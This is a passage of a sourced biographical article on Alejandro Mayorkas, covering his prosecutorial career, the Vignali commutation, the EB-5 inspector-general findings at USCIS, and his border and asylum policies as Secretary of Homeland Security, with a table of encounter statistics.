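# Alejandro Mayorkas: from federal prosecutor to Secretary of Homeland Security

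## Law school, the US Attorney's office in Los Angeles and private practice, 1981–2009

Alejandro Nicholas Mayorkas (born in Havana on November 24, 1959) is an American lawyer and a Democrat who served as Secretary of Homeland Security from February 2, 2021 to January 20, 2025. Before that he was the US Attorney in Los Angeles (December 1998 to April 2001), director of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (August 2009 to December 2013) and deputy secretary of Homeland Security (December 2013 to October 2016). Between government posts he practiced at two large law firms, O'Melveny & Myers and Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr. In February 2024 he became the first cabinet member impeached by the House of Representatives since 1876, and in April the Senate dismissed the charges without a trial.

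A US Attorney is the chief federal prosecutor in one of the country's 94 federal judicial districts. The president appoints each one with the Senate's consent, and the assistant US attorneys under them handle most of the courtroom work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a far bigger organization, formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 by combining 22 federal bodies. Mayorkas (2022) put its workforce at more than 250,000 in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, his testimony to a House committee. Within DHS, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for visas, green cards, work permits and citizenship, while other parts guard the border and carry out deportations.

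Mayorkas's parents fled Cuba with him in 1960, after the revolution, when he was a baby. The family lived in Miami and then settled in Los Angeles. He earned a history degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1981 and a law degree from Loyola Law School in Los Angeles in 1985. From 1986 to 1989 he was a litigation associate at Patterson, Belknap, Webb & Tyler in Los Angeles, where he prepared business and securities cases for trial.

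### Nine years as an assistant prosecutor

He joined the US Attorney's office in 1989. "It's going to sound corny, but I wanted to make a difference," he told Taub in *Mayorkas*, a 1999 profile for a Los Angeles business weekly. His first post was in the Asset Forfeiture Section. Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against property, in which the government asks a court to hand over money or goods tied to a crime, whether or not it also prosecutes the owner. Mayorkas worked on the seizure of more than $12 million from Steven Wymer, an investment adviser to institutions who had been convicted of fraud, and told Taub it was the largest white-collar forfeiture in the country at the time. The White House's *President Clinton Names Alejandro N. Mayorkas as United States Attorney* (1998) describes what is almost certainly the same case as "one of the largest" of its kind, with ten actions in four states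 against more than $10 million in assets.

In 1992 he moved to the Major Frauds Section, where he worked on securities fraud, bank fraud and money laundering cases. He also coordinated a task force against boiler rooms, telephone sales operations that pressured people, often elderly, into buying worthless investments.

His largest case there was a $300 million international money-laundering conspiracy, which ended in guilty verdicts. The Los Angeles Business Journal called it "Operation Money Cap" in its introduction to a 2000 interview with him. Loyola Law School's *Alejandro Mayorkas ’85 Confirmed to Lead Homeland Security* calls it "Operation Polarcap" and says that FBI director Louis Freeh commended him for his trial work on it. Polar Cap is very probably the right name, and "Money Cap" a reporter's mistake. Loyola also calls it the largest international money-laundering case in the nation.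 The White House announcement did not call it that, and described Mayorkas as one of several prosecutors on the case.

The trial of Heidi Fleiss brought him more attention. Fleiss, known in the press as the "Hollywood madam", ran a call-girl business. Prostitution is mostly a matter for state law, so the federal charges were conspiracy, tax fraud and money laundering. Mayorkas left the boiler-room task force to be one of the two lawyers who tried the case. The jury found Fleiss guilty, and she went to prison. She seems to have held little or no grudge against him. Houston, a reporter for the Los Angeles *Daily Journal*, heard Fleiss say "Bye, Ali" to him in court at what was likely his last appearance as a federal prosecutor.

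Mayorkas became chief of the General Crimes Section in 1996. New assistant US attorneys trained there on narcotics, violent crime, immigration and fraud cases. While chief, he taught trial advocacy at Loyola for a year.

### US Attorney for the Central District of California

The top job came open when President Clinton chose the US Attorney, Nora Manella, for a federal judgeship. Presidents usually take advice on these posts from a state's senators, and Dianne Feinstein of California recommended Mayorkas, then 38. The Los Angeles Times reported that his closest rival was his boss, Richard Drooyan, the office's second-in-command. The paper's sources said Mayorkas had strong support among Latino politicians.

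Clinton announced his choice of Mayorkas on December 17, 1998. Mayorkas took over four days later because Manella had already left to become a judge. He ran the office for more than seven months before the Senate confirmed him on August 3, 1999, by voice vote, with no record of how each senator voted. He was 39 when he started and, according to Loyola, the youngest US Attorney in the country.

The Los Angeles Times' *Mayorkas Confirmed to Head U.S. Atty. Office* reports that he would oversee 265 lawyers handling criminal and civil cases in a seven-county district. His first news conference, in January 1999, concerned Kingman Quon, a 22-year-old who had sent threatening emails to Latinos at universities, companies and the Internal Revenue Service and agreed to plead guilty to seven federal hate-crime violations. Mayorkas also created a Civil Rights Section in the office so that prosecutors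 could specialize in civil rights cases.

The best-known hate-crime prosecution of his tenure was of Buford Furrow, who in August 1999 shot children at a Jewish community center in Los Angeles and murdered a postal worker. The office also prosecuted Litton Industries, a defense contractor, for paying bribes abroad. It charged the 18th Street gang under RICO, the federal racketeering law, which lets prosecutors charge people for their part in a criminal organization instead of prosecuting each offense separately. It also brought death-penalty proceedings against the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang. It is hard to say how much of this work was Mayorkas's own, because a US Attorney sets priorities and answers for the results, but assistants try most of the cases.

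Fraud took up much of the rest. In a 2000 interview, Mayorkas said the district led the nation in bankruptcy-fraud prosecutions and that the Justice Department had picked Los Angeles as one of four areas to get extra resources against money laundering. The interviewer pressed him on Jeffrey Sudikoff, a satellite executive who had received a year in prison and a $3 million fine for insider trading, and suggested that the sentence was too lenient. Mayorkas said he was satisfied with it. He said lawmakers had chosen to reserve the harshest penalties for violent crime, though a telemarketer who preyed on the elderly could get five to ten years.

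### Rampart and the two teams

The same interview is mostly about Rampart, a division of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) at the center of a widening corruption scandal. In February 2000 the police chief, Bernard Parks, asked Mayorkas's office and the FBI to investigate alleged civil-rights abuses by officers there and elsewhere in the force. Parks then announced that he was sending information to the federal prosecutors instead of the county's district attorney, Gil Garcetti. The feud that followed grew so bitter that the mayor stepped in. Mayorkas denied being in the middle of a power struggle, and said that Rampart took up a quarter to half of his time, and lately perhaps more.

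His lawyers had joined an investigation that was already well under way, which gave them a legal problem. When a police department's internal affairs unit questions an officer about possible misconduct, the officer cannot refuse to answer by invoking the Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination. But if the answers turn out to have been compelled, prosecutors cannot use them against the officer in a criminal case. Lawyers call the sorting of such material a Garrity review, after a 1967 Supreme Court decision. A judge might throw the case out over a mistake, Mayorkas said, and the prosecutors themselves could face prosecution.

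The office therefore split its people into two teams that worked in complete separation. A "dirty team" read everything, including the internal affairs statements, and removed whatever an officer had been forced to say, along with its "fruits", evidence that investigators had found only because of a forced statement. A "clean team", which would bring the case, saw only what remained. Anyone who had served on the dirty team was, in his words, "forever tainted".

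Mayorkas used the example of Rafael Perez, a Rampart officer, to explain why prosecutors should not simply leave the internal affairs files shut. If Perez's statements counted as compelled, prosecutors could not use them against Perez, but they could use them against somebody else. Reviewers therefore have to establish who made each statement and whom it would be used against. The arrangement is weak because it depends on lawyers in the same office not talking to each other. Asked what would prevent that, Mayorkas pointed to professional ethics and added that a knowing breach would be illegal and would put the lawyer's job at risk, but he mentioned no outside check.

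### The Vignali commutation

Mayorkas's worst misjudgment as US Attorney concerned a case he had not prosecuted. In 1994 a federal court in Minneapolis convicted Carlos Vignali, of Los Angeles, for his part in a ring that had moved more than 800 pounds of cocaine, worth about $5 million, between the two cities. He received a sentence of about fourteen and a half years. His father Horacio, a wealthy businessman and political donor, set out to get him released. The legal route was a presidential commutation, which shortens a sentence but leaves the conviction standing.

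Many prominent people were involved before Mayorkas was. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Politicians Urged Pardon of Cocaine Dealer* reported letters from as early as 1996 by Cardinal Roger Mahony, the future mayor Antonio Villaraigosa and others, most of them asking for a careful review of the case. Lee Baca, later the county sheriff, had asked only for a prison closer to home.

The fullest account of Mayorkas's part is in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Justice Undone* (2002), which came from a Republican-led investigation into the clemency Clinton granted at the end of his presidency. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Two Biden Cabinet Picks Were Reprimanded For Roles In Clinton-Era ‘Pardongate’ Scandal*, from a conservative outlet, draws further detail from the committee's chapter on Vignali. In early 1999 Xavier Becerra, a Los Angeles congressman and friend of Vignali's father,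 Horacio, approached Mayorkas on Horacio's behalf. Mayorkas began, as a prosecutor should, by telephoning Todd Jones, the US Attorney in Minnesota responsible for the case. They spoke twice, and Jones told him that Vignali was a "major player" and "bad news", and that he should not "go there".

Mayorkas met the father, Horacio Vignali, anyway, and over the next two years saw him at community events and at several one-on-one meetings. Near the end of Clinton's term, Vignali asked him to call the White House, and Mayorkas did. He later told the committee that he did not remember the details of the conversation but conceded that the call had conveyed support for commuting the son's sentence. Eric Angel, one of the White House staff members he spoke to, remembered him saying that the sentence was too long.

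On January 20, 2001, his last day in office, Clinton commuted the sentence, and Vignali left prison after six years. The Justice Department's pardon attorney, who reviews such requests for the president, had recommended against commutation, as had the Minneapolis prosecutors.

Meredith Cabe, a lawyer in the White House counsel's office, told the committee that Mayorkas's call was significant because "very few prosecutors advocate clemency in any form." Four weeks after the release, Clinton's former chief of staff, John Podesta, said on television that the decision had support from a broad range of people in Los Angeles, including the US Attorney. Accounts of Bruce Lindsey, the deputy counsel who had at first opposed clemency, differ in emphasis. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Lindsey changed his mind after hearing from Mayorkas, while the Los Angeles Times' *Cabinet picks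 put focus on drug case* reported that he credited the calls and letters from California leaders as a group. Horacio Vignali also paid $204,200 to Hugh Rodham, the president's brother-in-law, to lobby for the release. According to the committee, Rodham falsely told Lindsey that the trial prosecutor favored it. The committee called Mayorkas's support "critical", and it may have been, but so many people were pressing for clemency that nobody can show his call decided the matter.

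Mayorkas at first refused to discuss it, telling the Los Angeles Times in February 2001, "I can't comment on it" (*L.A. Leaders’ Support Cited in Decision to Free Vignali*). Later that year he apologized to his staff in an email and said publicly that someone in his position could be expected to do "due diligence". "I made a mistake," he said. In an apology that Fox News reported when he was under consideration for secretary, he also said he had let sympathy for Vignali's parents cloud his judgment. The second explanation fits the facts better. He had asked the right person about Vignali and received a plain warning, so missing information can account for only part of the error.

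The committee found in 2002 that Mayorkas had supported the commutation while knowing little about the case, and that what he did know, including that the responsible prosecutors opposed it, counted against granting it. It called his support "totally inappropriate" for a senior federal prosecutor but did not accuse him of taking money or breaking the law.

Thirteen Democrats and one independent on the House Committee on Government Reform signed a dissent, printed with the committee's report, that attacked the whole investigation as partisan. They wrote that the majority had mixed facts with suppositions and drawn every possible inference against Clinton, his advisers and people who had argued for clemency on behalf of others. That last group would include Mayorkas, but the dissent never mentions him. Its only point about the Vignali case concerns what Rodham had said about Hillary Clinton.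 The dissenters' main complaint was that the majority hinted at corruption where the evidence showed only bad judgment. The committee found roughly that Mayorkas had shown bad judgment, so the dissent largely leaves that finding unchallenged.

Accounts also differ on who called whom. At his 2013 confirmation hearing for deputy secretary, Mayorkas said that he had spoken up for Vignali after the White House contacted him. The *Wall Street Journal* pointed out in 2015 that he had told his staff in a 2001 email that he "called the White House counsel's office". The Daily Caller News Foundation recounts both versions, and the committee's account, in which the father asked and Mayorkas then called, matches the email. The email is better evidence because he wrote it within the year, while his testimony came twelve years later. The White House may also have called him at some point, and he may later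 have confused the calls.

### O'Melveny & Myers and the Obama transition

Mayorkas stepped down as US Attorney on April 20, 2001, three months into the presidency of George W. Bush. In September he joined O'Melveny & Myers as a litigation partner and stayed for almost eight years. Outside the firm, he served on a California State Senate commission that looked for ways to make criminal proceedings fairer, and he chaired the board of Bet Tzedek, a legal services organization. In 2008 the *National Law Journal* named him one of the 50 most influential minority lawyers in America.

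After the election that November, Barack Obama's transition team put Mayorkas in charge of the group preparing the handover of the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The Vignali case soon returned to the newspapers, because Obama had offered Becerra a cabinet post and nominated Eric Holder, who was deputy attorney general at the time of the commutation, as attorney general. The Los Angeles Times identified Mayorkas as the third person in Obama's circle with a connection to the case. The coverage did him no visible harm, and in May 2009 Obama nominated him to run USCIS. The Senate confirmed him that August, again by voice vote.

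## Director of the immigration agency, deputy secretary and WilmerHale, 2009–2020

Mayorkas became director of USCIS in August 2009 by a voice vote that he later described as unanimous. The agency had about 19,000 employees and contractors in 223 locations. In 2012 it received more than six million requests, including almost 900,000 for citizenship and 1.2 million for permission to work, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation into Employee Complaints* (2015).

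### DACA in 60 days

On June 15, 2012, President Obama announced that the government would stop deporting some people who had been brought to the country illegally as children. Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, gave USCIS 60 days to start the program, called Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). Deferred action is a decision not to deport someone for a period, even though the law would allow deportation. The administration relied on it because Congress had failed to pass a law giving these people permanent status.

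DACA applicants had to have arrived in the US before the age of 16, been under 31 on the day of the announcement, and lived in the country continuously since June 15, 2007. They also had to be in school, have finished high school or an equivalent, or have an honorable discharge from the armed forces or Coast Guard. A felony, a significant misdemeanor or three lesser misdemeanors disqualified an applicant. Those who qualified received two years of renewable protection from deportation and could get a work permit. DACA did not give them a green card or a path to one.

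USCIS had to design a form, set a fee of $465, arrange fingerprinting and background checks, and train staff to judge a new kind of application. It also had to decide how people who had good reason to avoid official paperwork could prove five years of residence. And it had to promise applicants that it would not normally pass their details to the officers who carry out deportations. USCIS began accepting applications on August 15, and about 82,000 people applied in the first month. A year after the launch, more than 550,000 had applied and USCIS had approved some 430,000. Obama and Napolitano set the policy, but Mayorkas deserves much of the credit for getting it to work on time.

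Two smaller programs also drew praise. After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, USCIS used parole, which lets people stay in the country temporarily without formal admission, to help bring in more than 1,000 orphans whom American families were already adopting. Later that year, for the first time, the agency issued all 10,000 visas that Congress allows annually for crime victims who help the police.

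### How USCIS decides an EB-5 case

The EB-5 investor program made up only a few thousand of the agency's more than five million decisions a year, but it harmed Mayorkas's reputation more than the rest of his work there. An investor had to put $1 million, or $500,000 in an area of high unemployment, into a business that would create or preserve at least ten full-time jobs. Those who invested through a regional center, an organization that pools investors' money for projects in one area, could count jobs that economists predicted the spending would create indirectly, as well as the business's own hires.

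USCIS first decides whether to approve the center, based on its business plan and job forecasts. Each investor then files a petition with evidence that the money was lawfully obtained and is invested in a qualifying business. Approval brings two years of conditional residence, after which the investor must show that the project met its requirements, including job creation. An investor who cannot show this faces deportation proceedings. A center or investor turned down at an earlier stage can appeal to USCIS's Administrative Appeals Office.

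By most accounts the program was in poor shape in 2009. Mayorkas wrote that it had about nine case officers, no meaningful economic expertise and no application fee for regional centers. Maria Odom, the independent ombudsman who handles complaints about USCIS, agreed that the program was "seriously deficient" when he arrived and credited him with hiring economists and issuing overdue guidance. Her comments appear in *Leadership Challenges at the Department of Homeland Security* (2015), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of two hearings.

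The agency also had rules about outside contact, some of which came from Mayorkas. From December 2009, staff who discussed a particular EB-5 case with an outsider had to record the conversation or put detailed minutes in the file. In April 2010 Mayorkas sent all employees a memo against preferential treatment, warning that the appearance of it could do as much damage as actual preferential treatment. The memo gave meeting with some interested parties while excluding others as one example of a violation.

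### The Inspector General's investigation

An employee complained about Mayorkas to the department's inspector general in September 2012, but the investigation did not really begin until 2013. John Roth, who became inspector general in March 2014, published the results on March 24, 2015. His office had conducted about 50 interviews, collected more than a million emails and files, which it searched rather than read in full, and analyzed over 40,000 phone records. More than 15 employees who had dealt directly with Mayorkas, some of them very senior, described favored treatment for certain applicants. Roth said one or two such witnesses would be typical.

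Roth found that in three matters Mayorkas had communicated with outsiders about the substance of their cases and then intervened in ways that benefited them. He concluded that each matter would have been decided differently without Mayorkas's intervention, but he could not determine Mayorkas's motives.

The Sony case, which has the fullest records, concerned a Los Angeles film center operated by CanAm, a company headed by Tom Rosenfeld. USCIS had previously approved investors in the center's Lions Gate films although the studio was not obliged to take their money. Lions Gate left much of it unused, so many of those investors probably could not have shown that they had created any jobs. In the spring and early summer of 2011, more than 200 people applied to invest in Sony films on what staff considered the same terms.

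By June 2, officials in California had drafted a denial. On June 13 someone in the Los Angeles mayor's office emailed Mayorkas about the petitions, and he forwarded the message to senior staff as urgent. They told him the investors did not appear to qualify. On June 29 he acknowledged that the petitions might have "fatal deficiencies", and by July 7, according to a senior official's email, he had told staff to issue the denials without further meetings.

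On July 15 Mayorkas, who was on vacation, spoke by phone with Edward Rendell, a former Democratic governor of Pennsylvania who had lobbied him the year before about another CanAm center. Within an hour Mayorkas ordered staff to stop the denials and reopen any that had gone out. He talked to Rosenfeld the same evening and at least twice more over the next few weeks. Investors in two CanAm centers were suing USCIS at the time, and the agency's lawyers had advised him in 2010 to avoid contact with Rosenfeld. Mayorkas did not recall that advice. On August 23 he began refusing Rosenfeld's requests to talk, saying it would be inappropriate.

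In late October staff were again ready to deny the petitions, because nothing obliged Sony to take the money. On November 10 Sony's lawyer emailed USCIS that the studio was committed to using it. A week later headquarters told staff to approve the pending petitions.

Sony's promise answered the main objection, though one official thought a "mere email" was thin evidence. The approvals in November are therefore easier to defend than the halt in July. Mayorkas told investigators that he could not remember why he had reversed himself, but said it was not because Rendell had asked. He said the Secretary's office had asked him to speak with Rendell, who complained about a Pennsylvania water project. The only evidence the investigators found of such a request was from August 2010, eleven months before the call. The timing is strong evidence that the call prompted the halt. But nobody has established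 what Rendell said, and he may have given Mayorkas a good reason to look again.

A second film case is harder to defend. By January 2013 staff had prepared to deny more than 240 petitions for Time Warner films, but one employee had already approved a petition by mistake. Rosenfeld argued in a call to Mayorkas that the agency should follow its own precedent and approve the rest. Mayorkas then ordered staff to set up a review board, which met once, in March, and kept no record of the hearing. It sided with Rosenfeld, and headquarters gave staff two weeks to approve 249 petitions. "It is absurd to me to accord deference to simple mistakes," one official wrote. Mayorkas replied that he had proposed an expert board in 2011 and that investors who had relied on an earlier approval could suffer badly if the agency reversed its position. The risk to investors was real, but it hardly explains why one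 mistaken approval should have decided all the other petitions.

In the Las Vegas case, about 230 investors were to help finance the SLS hotel and casino. USCIS refused to expedite their petitions in December 2012 because the project's backers had agreed to the tight loan deadline. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, called Mayorkas on January 8, 2013, and Mayorkas asked a senior official to look into it. A Commerce Department official who had worked with Mayorkas in Los Angeles also wrote in support. Headquarters granted the request, and staff had to prepare weekly updates for Reid's office for about six months. But Mayorkas insisted that expediting the petitions meant only a faster review, and that security checks would take as long as they needed.

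GreenTech Automotive was an electric-car company chaired by Terry McAuliffe, a former head of the Democratic National Committee. Its investors came through Gulf Coast, a center run by Anthony Rodham, whose brother Hugh had lobbied for Vignali's release. In July 2011 the appeals office was about to reject Gulf Coast's plans on three grounds when Mayorkas asked to see the decision, something no USCIS director was known to have done before. He argued against all three and offered to take the decision home and rewrite it, but staff talked him out of it. At a later meeting he asked an official whether the office had reached its new view "of your own free will". The office still rejected the appeal in September, but only on geography. It had dropped its objections about investors' control and whether their money was at risk, which cleared the way for investors in a nearly identical Virginia center.

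Roth said that all three matters would have been "decided differently," although in Las Vegas the intervention changed the speed of review, and in the GreenTech appeal it changed the reasoning but not the immediate result. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat, asked him whether his statement was a finding or merely what employees believed. Roth pointed to the documents, including the draft denials in the film case. The documents show how staff were planning to decide but cannot establish whether they were right.

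### His defense and what Roth found

Mayorkas answered in a 32-page statement, printed with the report, and offered to take a polygraph test. He wrote that he learned about the agency's problems through individual cases and got involved when one raised a difficult question of law, policy or procedure, regardless of who asked. He had intervened in a foreign adoption at the request of Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who thanked him, and had helped two disabled children from Africa whom USCIS had given 30 days to leave. He also pointed out that he had regularly shared messages about GreenTech with the agency's lawyers. In January 2011, six months before he took up the appeal, staff had suggested that two of the objections to the project "may be surmountable".

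These examples make it much less likely that Mayorkas intervened only for rich or well-connected Democrats. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, added in April that prominent Republicans had contacted Mayorkas about the same three cases, and criticized Roth for leaving them out. But the defense is stronger for GreenTech than for Sony, where Mayorkas could not say what legal or policy question had led him to stop the denials. Even if he was open with colleagues, as he claimed, that did not satisfy the requirement to record conversations about EB-5 cases, and investigators found no record of what he and Rendell had discussed.

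Mayorkas testified on April 30, 2015, that he regretted the perception he had created but had done his job. He told lawmakers he had involved himself in more visa cases than he could count, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. "I did not let errors go unchecked," he said, according to an account reposted by Beverly Hills Immigration Law (2015). He maintained that he had helped the agency decide the cases correctly.

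The public argument often ran together three different charges:

- **An appearance of favoritism.** Roth found this. He judged that employees had reasonably believed Mayorkas favored powerful people, which is a weaker claim than saying that he meant to.
- **A breach of ethics policy.** Roth found this too. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Mayorkas had broken agency policies, including his own 2010 memo, and "an ethical canon" requiring federal employees to avoid the appearance of violating ethical standards.
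- **A breach of law.** Roth did not find one. He saw no criminal activity, and he reached no conclusion on whether the visa decisions themselves complied with the law.

Thompson said, correctly, that Roth had not found any case improperly decided, but Roth had not cleared the decisions either. Thompson also quoted the report's statement that Mayorkas's decisions were "legitimately within his purview". That passage concerns his reorganization of the agency and its general rules, not the three disputed cases.

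Jeh Johnson, who had succeeded Napolitano as secretary, kept "full confidence" in Mayorkas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security watchdog faults visa official for helping insiders*. Johnson also asked his staff for a way to protect EB-5 decisions from outside influence. Grassley, who had earlier been grateful to Mayorkas, said the report showed that Mayorkas's ethics and judgment were questionable.

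### Deputy secretary of Homeland Security

Obama had nominated Mayorkas for deputy secretary, the department's second-highest post, in June 2013, well before the findings came out. The Associated Press reported on the GreenTech allegations the next month, and Mayorkas told senators at his confirmation hearing that they were "unequivocally false". Republicans wanted to wait for the inspector general to finish investigating. Democrats, who had just made it possible to end debate on most nominees by a simple majority, went ahead, and the Senate confirmed him 54 to 41 along party lines on December 20.

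Senators voted without some relevant evidence. Caldwell reported for the Associated Press in 2015 that the news agency had requested Mayorkas's emails mentioning Rodham and received more than 200 pages, mostly censored. The pages included messages in which he declined to get involved, but they omitted a January 2013 email in which he forwarded to staff Rodham's complaint about delays and marked it as highly important. It is unclear why the department left that email out. It would have weakened the impression that Mayorkas kept his distance, though it would not have proved favoritism.

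As deputy, Mayorkas worked a good deal on cybersecurity. Senator Carper, a Delaware Democrat, credited him in *Sen. Carper Statement on the DHS Inspector General’s Report* with helping to coordinate the response to the breach of USIS, a large government contractor, and to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Carper also said Mayorkas had led an independent panel on the Secret Service, but he seems to have confused two inquiries. Four outsiders sat on the panel, while Mayorkas led the department's own review of how a man with a knife climbed the White House fence and entered the building in September 2014.

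He also helped negotiate a cyber agreement with China. On September 25, 2015, Obama and President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The two countries also set up a hotline and regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, which began that December.

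Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a while, but the security firm FireEye, which reported a steep drop in June 2016, dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American indictments of Chinese hackers and a reorganization of China's military may have contributed as much as the agreement did. The agreement probably led to some restraint for a short time, but by late 2018 US officials were openly accusing China of breaking it.

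After Obama announced in December 2014 that he would restore relations with Cuba, Mayorkas led the department's side of the talks with the government his parents had fled. The talks covered port and cargo security and search and rescue at sea. The largest change in migration policy came in January 2017, after Mayorkas had left the department, when Obama ended the practice of letting most Cubans who reached American soil stay.

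Mayorkas also led the department's response to two epidemics. From October 2014, during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, DHS routed travelers from Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea through five American airports, where officers took their temperatures and asked about possible exposure. Such screening was of little use against Zika in 2016, because mosquitoes spread the virus and most infected people have no symptoms.

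### WilmerHale

In October 2016 Mayorkas left the government to become a partner in the Washington office of the law firm WilmerHale. He advised clients on cybersecurity, crisis management and government investigations, work that drew on his experience as a prosecutor and senior official. He stayed throughout Donald Trump's first term. In November 2020 President-elect Joe Biden chose him to lead the Department of Homeland Security, where he had been deputy secretary.

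## Secretary of Homeland Security, 2021–2025: the border, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence

The Senate confirmed Mayorkas on February 2, 2021, by 56 votes to 43, and Vice President Kamala Harris swore him in the same day. He was the first person born in Latin America to lead the department. Former secretaries Tom Ridge and Michael Chertoff, who served under George W. Bush, had backed him, as had his former bosses, Napolitano and Johnson. The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police organization, also supported him.

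Six Republicans voted for him. Most of the others objected to his views on immigration, especially his support for halting border wall construction and offering a path to citizenship to people in the country illegally. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri blocked a quick vote. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, urged his colleagues to vote no and brought up the EB-5 findings.

### Separated families and Title 42

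In 2018 the Trump administration took several thousand children from parents who had crossed the border illegally. Officials prosecuted the parents and deported many of them without their children, and did not keep records good enough to match the children with their parents. On the day Mayorkas took office, Biden created a task force to reunite the families and made Mayorkas its chair. Aid groups and lawyers helped trace parents abroad, who could then come to the US on parole. By early 2023 the task force had reunited about 600 children with their parents, and roughly 1,000 cases remained.

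Mayorkas also inherited Title 42, a public health power that the Trump administration had used since March 2020 to turn people back at the border because of COVID-19. Officers could expel someone within hours without hearing an asylum claim. But an expulsion carried no penalty, as he explained in *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023), the Council on Foreign Relations' record of a speech and discussion. A formal removal under immigration law bars a person from returning for five years, while someone expelled under Title 42 could try again the next day, and many did.

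The administration tried to end Title 42 in 2022, but courts kept it in force until May 11, 2023. DHS then went back to formal removals and added a rule that made most people ineligible for asylum if they crossed illegally without first seeking protection in another country. People could instead use CBP One, a government phone app, to book an appointment at an official border crossing. Border Patrol apprehensions on the southern border dropped to about 100,000 that June, but by September they were above 200,000.

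### Parole programs, the Senate bill and the asylum limits

Before Title 42 ended, Mayorkas had begun to combine new legal routes with penalties for people who did not use them. "Deterrence alone will not solve the challenge of migration," he told the Council. From January 5, 2023, up to 30,000 Cubans, Haitians, Nicaraguans and Venezuelans a month could fly to the US on two-year parole if they had a financial sponsor in the country and passed background checks. Mexico agreed to take back up to 30,000 people a month from the same four countries if they crossed illegally.

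By April, Mayorkas said, the number of people from those countries arriving at the southern border had dropped by 95%, although Venezuelan arrivals had started to rise again. The early drop was real, but the program replaced many illegal crossings with legal arrivals, so it reduced the total number of people coming by much less.

Crossings peaked in December 2023. Border authorities recorded 302,034 encounters on the southern border that month, according to Isacson's *Migration at the U.S.-Mexico border through December 2023*. In an NPR exit interview, published by Michigan Public as *Departing DHS Secretary Mayorkas contends he delivered border security in the end* (2025), Mayorkas said the peak was "directly attributable" to Mexico's migration agency running out of money. After he and Secretary of State Antony Blinken went to Mexico to press for the money, Mexico resumed stopping migrants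 on their way north, and crossings fell.

Congress had by then twice refused the administration's requests for extra border money. Mayorkas joined negotiations among three senators, the Republican James Lankford, the Democrat Chris Murphy and the independent Kyrsten Sinema, who published a bill on February 4, 2024. It would have:

- required DHS to stop taking most asylum claims between official crossings when encounters averaged 5,000 a day over a week;
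- raised the standard that people must meet at their first asylum interview;
- let asylum officers, instead of the overloaded immigration courts, decide many claims within months;
- provided about $20 billion for the border, as part of a larger package of aid for Ukraine and Israel.

Donald Trump, then running for president again, told Republicans to reject the Senate border bill. Some Democrats thought it was too harsh. Three days after the bill was published, it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. Mayorkas said opponents had "politically torpedoed" it.

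Biden then acted alone, issuing a proclamation on June 4, 2024 that closed asylum to most people who crossed the border between official crossings. It was to stay in force until two weeks after the daily average of such crossings fell below 1,500. Officers no longer asked people whether they feared going home. Those who raised this fear themselves faced a stricter test and, in most cases, could get only lesser forms of protection. Unaccompanied children and people with CBP One appointments were exempt.

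Border Patrol encounters fell 60% between May and December 2024, to about 47,300, the lowest level since August 2020 apart from November's similar figure, according to KXO Radio. OPB's *Border crossings in December trend low as Biden administration wraps up* (2025) reports that Mayorkas credited the proclamation. WOLA's *Weekly U.S.-Mexico Border Update* (2025) also gives the new rule as the main reason, although WOLA is a human rights group that opposes such limits. But encounters had already dropped from almost 250,000 in December 2023 to about 118,000 in May, before the rule existed. That earlier fall was nearly twice as large in absolute numbers, and Mexican enforcement probably explains much of it.

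Mayorkas told NPR that the border was "more secure than it was at the end of 2019", with fewer daily encounters. This is true compared with the 2019 average of more than 60,000 Border Patrol apprehensions a month, but wrong for the end of that year, since the December figure was about 33,000.

### What the encounter figures count

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of DHS that guards the border, publishes several counts. Arthur (2024) explains in *Breaking Down the FY 2024 Southwest Border Numbers* that an encounter can be either a Border Patrol apprehension of someone who crossed illegally or a finding by officers at an official crossing that a person has no right to enter. The nationwide count includes airports and the Canadian border. The government's fiscal year starts in October, so the first row below includes almost four months of Trump's presidency.

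| Period | Nationwide encounters | Southwest border, all encounters | Southwest border, Border Patrol only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | 1.96 million | 1.73 million | 1.66 million |
| Fiscal 2022 | 2.77 million | 2.38 million | 2.21 million |
| Fiscal 2023 | 3.20 million | 2.48 million | 2.05 million |
| Fiscal 2024 | 2.90 million | 2.14 million | 1.53 million |
| October–December 2024 | 0.39 million | 0.30 million | 0.15 million |

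Fiscal 2022 set the record for people caught crossing illegally from Mexico, and fiscal 2023 set the record for all encounters, both on that border and nationwide. Secondary sources often call one or the other "the record" without specifying the count. None of the yearly totals supports the claim by Arthur, who writes for a group that favors lower immigration, that it would be fair to call fiscal 2024 the worst year ever. That year did include the month with the most encounters, December 2023, when U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2025) recorded 370,883 nationwide.

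The table counts encounters rather than people, so someone expelled three times under Title 42 appears three times. Repeat attempts made up a larger share of the total while Title 42 was in force, so the number of different people probably grew more between 2021 and 2023 than the number of encounters did. Parole and CBP One also shifted encounters toward official entry points, which accounted for nearly half of the nationwide total in fiscal 2024, compared with 15% in fiscal 2021. Many of the encounters there involved people who had come by appointment.

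All of these figures exclude "gotaways", people whom agents or cameras detect crossing but nobody catches. Mayorkas told senators in October 2023 that there had been more than 600,000 in the past fiscal year. USAFacts' *What can the data tell us about unauthorized immigration?* points out that nobody can count those who cross undetected. Mayorkas preferred to judge the border by the share caught, meaning apprehensions divided by apprehensions plus gotaways. He put it at close to 80%, about the same as in earlier years. That share is a fair measure of how well agents work but a poor one of how many people get in, because if attempts double and agents still catch 80%, gotaways double too.

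### Why so many people came

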